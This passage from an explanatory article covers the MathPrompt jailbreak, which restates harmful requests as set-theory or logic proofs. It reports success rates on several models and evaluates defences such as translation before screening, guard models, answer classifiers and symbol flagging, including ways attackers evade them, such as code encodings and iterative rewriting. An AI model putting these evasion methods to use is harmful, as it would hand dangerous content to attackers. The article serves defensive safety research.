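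The attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini, the only model in both studies, 77.5% of the time in 2024 and 60.4% or 70.0% of the time in the retest, depending on the benchmark. OpenAI may have updated the model in between, but the change of method could easily account for a drop of this size. The rate for Anthropic's models fell by less, from 69.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to 56.6% or 64.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the retest, so the fall isn't evidence that the newer model is safer. Comparisons within the retest are more reliable, though GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini ran with OpenAI's default randomness, so another run might give slightly different rates.

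GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest models in the retest, came out in 2025. There appear to be no published results for MathPrompt on models released later in 2026.

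## Defences and what they cost

Bethany and colleagues called for wider red-teaming and for safeguards that cover symbolic mathematics, but they didn't test any safeguards. The most direct evidence since then concerns translation, in which a model turns the encoded request back into plain language before a guard model reads it. In a 2026 test, translation stopped nearly all set-theory attacks with some guard models, but the guard models that stopped the most attacks also blocked harmless requests most often.

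### Training the model to recognise the request

An obvious response to the 2024 results is to add encoded requests to safety training. Examples should be easy to produce, since developers can use a model to encode requests just as attackers do. But the target model might learn to refuse only requests in the notation it was trained on, much as Claude v1.3 apparently learned to refuse role-play attacks but not others.

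The 2026 retest, *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, restated requests as proofs in formal logic as well as in set theory. Across GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, the logic version succeeded 42% of the time on average and the set-theory version 37%. The paper suggests that newer models may recognise set-theory patterns more readily than long chains of deduction. But the gap could be chance, and on one of the two benchmarks GPT-5 resisted the logic version slightly better than the set-theory version.

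A more general approach is to train the model to work out what a request means, whatever its notation, before deciding whether to answer. This relies on the model's ability to read mathematics, so the defence should improve as the model does. When Chua and colleagues disguised requests as computer code, part of the model's internal signal of harmfulness returned only once the model was writing its answer. Restating the request first might give the model a chance to detect the harm before it starts to comply.

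This defence fails if the model can't accurately restate the request in plain English. In the translation test described below, two small models conveyed the original request from its set-theory version only 44% and 23% of the time. Neither was specially trained for the task, so a model that was might do much better.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which reason through a request before answering, resisted MathPrompt better than GPT-4o mini, which answers without this step. This fits the idea that reasoning helps, but OpenAI changed much else between these models, so the retest can't show that reasoning made the difference.

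### Translating before screening

*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* proposed, but did not test, putting a second model in front of the target model to reconstruct the plain-language request, which an ordinary guard model could then screen. Three of its authors and nine others have since built such a system and, in *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested it on two small open models that read both text and images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

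If a request includes an image, the target model first transcribes the text in it. It then restates the whole request in a sentence or two of plain English, and is instructed not to answer it. A guard model reads the restatement and blocks the request if it looks harmful. Otherwise the target model answers the original request. In a stricter version, the guard model also reads the text that was restated and blocks the request if either text looks harmful.

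The test used 100 harmful requests from *HarmBench*, each in eleven encodings. Five were text: set theory (the MathPrompt version), formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 and computer code. The other six put the request into an image. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of a request's eleven versions produced a harmful answer, because a real attacker can use whichever one works. To measure over-refusal, they gave the same systems 300 harmless requests, once as text and once as images.

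They tried five guard models. The table shows the one with the lowest combined attack success rate at each stage.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-VL: requests broken | Qwen2.5-VL: over-refusal | InternVL3: requests broken | InternVL3: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 26% | 94% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 66% | 29% | 82% | 59% |
| WildGuard with translation | 68% | 62% | 70% | 82% |
| WildGuard with translation, also reading the original text | 43% | 83% | 49% | 89% |

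Translation made attacks less successful for most of the encodings, but for code it raised the success rate from 36% to 52%, averaged over all the guard models and both target models. The restatement tended to describe what the program did and leave out the request hidden in it, so the guard model received text that looked harmless. An attacker who can choose an encoding would choose code, which is why translation lowered the combined success rate so little.

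Screening the original text as well lowered the combined success rate for every guard model on both target models, to between 43% and 69%, but over-refusal reached 83% to 91% with three of the five guard models. Llama Guard 3 was the main exception, with over-refusal of 36% on Qwen, but 49% of the harmful requests still got through in at least one encoding. Zhang and colleagues measured 30 combinations of guard model, target model and setting, and none brought the combined success rate down to 40% while keeping over-refusal below 70%.

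These over-refusal figures come from tests on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests chosen because they look suspicious. Even with no defence, Qwen refused 26% of them and InternVL3 refused 60%. The figures are useful for comparing defences, but they are a poor guide to how many everyday requests a defence would block.

### Results for MathPrompt alone

The combined figure is also a poor measure of how well a defence stops MathPrompt, since a defence could stop every mathematical request and still score badly because of code and images. Zhang and colleagues report set theory separately. With no defence, Qwen gave harmful answers to 47 of the 100 set-theory requests. The next table shows how each guard model changed that number, alongside its over-refusal on the harmless text and images.

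| Guard model | Set-theory success, guard alone | Set-theory success, with translation | Over-refusal, guard alone | Over-refusal, with translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 12% | 1% | 48.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 17% | 4% | 49.3% | 62.0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 43% | 5% | 65.2% | 59.2% |
| ThinkGuard | 42% | 19% | 44.3% | 47.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 29% | 29.0% | 33.2% |

This result is much better than the combined figure suggests. Averaged over both target models, the set-theory success rate fell from 32% with a guard model alone to 14% with translation. Reading the original text as well lowered it only to 13%. That extra step, which raised over-refusal to 83% or more, therefore did almost nothing against MathPrompt. A developer worried only about mathematics could leave it out, although attackers could then switch to code.

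The table also shows that guard models differ a lot in how well they handle set notation. WildGuard blocked 54 of the 100 encoded requests without a translation and 92 with one. ThinkGuard and GuardReasoner-VL made hardly any difference unless they were given a translation.

With translation, the guard models rank in the same order for blocking attacks as for refusing harmless requests. WildGuard blocked the most of both, and Llama Guard 3 the least. Five models is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because translation gives a guard model text it can classify, and how much it then blocks depends on how strict it is.

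Translation may not increase over-refusal on text. WildGuard's rise in the table came entirely from images, which it couldn't read before. On text, its over-refusal fell from 79% to 68% because the restatements toned down suspicious wording. This is encouraging, since MathPrompt is a text attack. But the harmless requests were ordinary questions, not mathematics, so the test doesn't show whether translation would make a student's exercise on sets look alarming.

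Qwen's restatements conveyed the original request in only 44% of cases, yet WildGuard blocked 92% of the encoded requests. A restatement can lose the specific request but still mention a harmful subject, which may be enough for a strict guard model to block it. If so, WildGuard would probably also block some legitimate mathematics that touches on such subjects.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether better translation would help. They reworded the translation instructions in two ways and repeated the test with WildGuard. One rewording left the set-theory success rate at 3%, and the other raised it to 12%. They also tried a translator about ten times larger, Llama 3.3 70B. In the stricter version of the defence, the set-theory success rate with GuardReasoner-VL then rose from 6% to 12%. That increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that a larger translator solves the problem.

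Paraphrasing is not a substitute for translation as a defence. The same test included SemanticSmooth, an earlier defence that paraphrases a request several times, has the target model answer each version, and returns an answer consistent with the majority. The success rate of set-theory prompts on Qwen fell from 47% to 40% with five paraphrases and to 44% with ten, but either drop could be due to chance.

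All of these rates are probably somewhat too low, because the judge, GPT-5 mini, missed 23% of the harmful answers in a check against 100 human labels. It also wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Only 14 of the 100 answers were to set-theory requests, and the judge got 11 of those right. These errors matter less when comparing a guard model alone with the same guard model plus translation, because those differences are mostly large.

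A determined attacker would also adapt. In a separate experiment without mathematical encoding, Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite each request up to eight times in response to refusals. Against WildGuard with translation, the success rate rose from 7% without this feedback to 38% with it (31% in a repeat run). The defended system eventually answered 94% of the requests, but most of the answers were harmless because the rewriting had removed what made the request dangerous. It is unknown whether feedback would help MathPrompt as much.

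Translation also takes computing time. Across all the encodings, the system made about 2.2 times as many calls to the target model as a guard model alone and took 1.9 times as long. Requests without images take less computing time because there is nothing to transcribe.

### Screening answers

A guard model can screen the answer instead of the request. This suits MathPrompt because the target model responds in ordinary language, so the guard model doesn't have to process set notation. Zhang and colleagues screened only requests, but they point out that a successful attack still has to produce a harmful answer, which a monitor could catch.

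The 2024 experiment offers some indirect evidence that a model could filter out harmful answers before they reach the user. It used a model to judge the answers, and people agreed with most of that model's labels, so a similar model might have blocked most of the harmful answers. But the judge was also given the original question in plain words, which made its task easier. A filter in a real chat system would have only the encoded version, and it would need to avoid false alarms on a huge number of ordinary conversations.

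*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Anthropic. It starts from a written list of permitted and restricted content, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers in both categories. The developers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the results.

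One classifier checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the target model generates it. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Because this classifier doesn't need the complete answer, users can still see the text as it is generated.

To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break it, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to use a single general method to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though some participants did extract harmful information. One apparent success depended on a mistake in the surrounding software, which briefly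 kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it.

That early version also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version for chemical weapons alone. In automated tests it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On real traffic to Anthropic's chat service, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests, and it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals can't be compared with the much higher over-refusal in the translation test, because that test used requests chosen to look suspicious rather than everyday traffic.

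Judging from its design, there is good reason to expect this defence to help against MathPrompt, because the answers are in plain language and the training examples include disguised requests. The main doubt is scope, since the improved classifiers covered one narrow subject and the MathPrompt test questions covered many kinds of harm. Restricting more subjects gives a classifier more opportunities to block something harmless. Having a filter also doesn't guarantee protection; Gemini's default filters, for example, did little in 2024.

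An attacker could also try to get the answer in coded form so that the classifier screening answers doesn't flag it. Sharma and colleagues anticipated this and trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication or disguise the output. Each classifier can therefore catch some attacks that the other misses, and a system that screened only answers would be easier to get around.

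### Flagging dense notation

*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* also suggests, but does not test, flagging requests with an unusually high density of mathematical symbols. This would take very little computation, since a program can count symbols without a language model, but it looks like the weakest of the defences discussed here.

A symbol count doesn't show what a request means, so it can't distinguish an encoded request from a homework problem. If one in 10,000 requests with dense notation were an attack, a filter that blocked them all would reject 9,999 harmless requests for each attack it stopped. Nearly all of the harm would fall on people who use models for real mathematics. The filter would also target the wrong feature, because adding notation without restating the request barely helped the attack. An attacker could also lower the symbol count by writing much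 of a set-theory problem in words.

A developer might still use symbol density to choose which requests to translate, which would spare other users the delay. This would first need testing on real mathematics, for the same reason translation does.

Making a model safer could also hurt people doing mathematics if it made the model worse at the subject. Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) provide some reassurance in *SAFEMATH*, although they studied a different problem, in which the harmful material is in plain view and no request is hidden. They rewrote about 1,900 school arithmetic problems so that the stories contained violence, hatred, fraud or other harmful material while the arithmetic stayed the same. The model was meant to solve each problem without repeating the harmful material.

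Their method steers the model while it runs and involves no safety training. From pairs of safe and unsafe answers, they calculated a direction in the model's activations that leads towards safe answers. They calculated a second direction from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. At each layer of the model, they then added both:

new activations = old activations + α × (correctness direction) + β × (safety direction)

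α and β set the strength of each direction, and a final step scales the result back to its original length so the rest of the model can use it normally. With both directions applied, mathematical accuracy rose by 2–5%.

So safer answers don't have to be less accurate. But one of the two directions was meant to improve accuracy, and it may account for the whole gain. For one model, the best setting made the accuracy direction three times as strong as the safety direction. The result doesn't show that the safety direction is harmless by itself, and it is even weaker evidence about the effect of training a model to refuse encoded requests.

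Basu and colleagues' aim could still be a good one for defending against MathPrompt. A model that solved the abstract problem but left out the harmful content would give an attacker nothing useful, and a student with a real question about sets would still get an answer.
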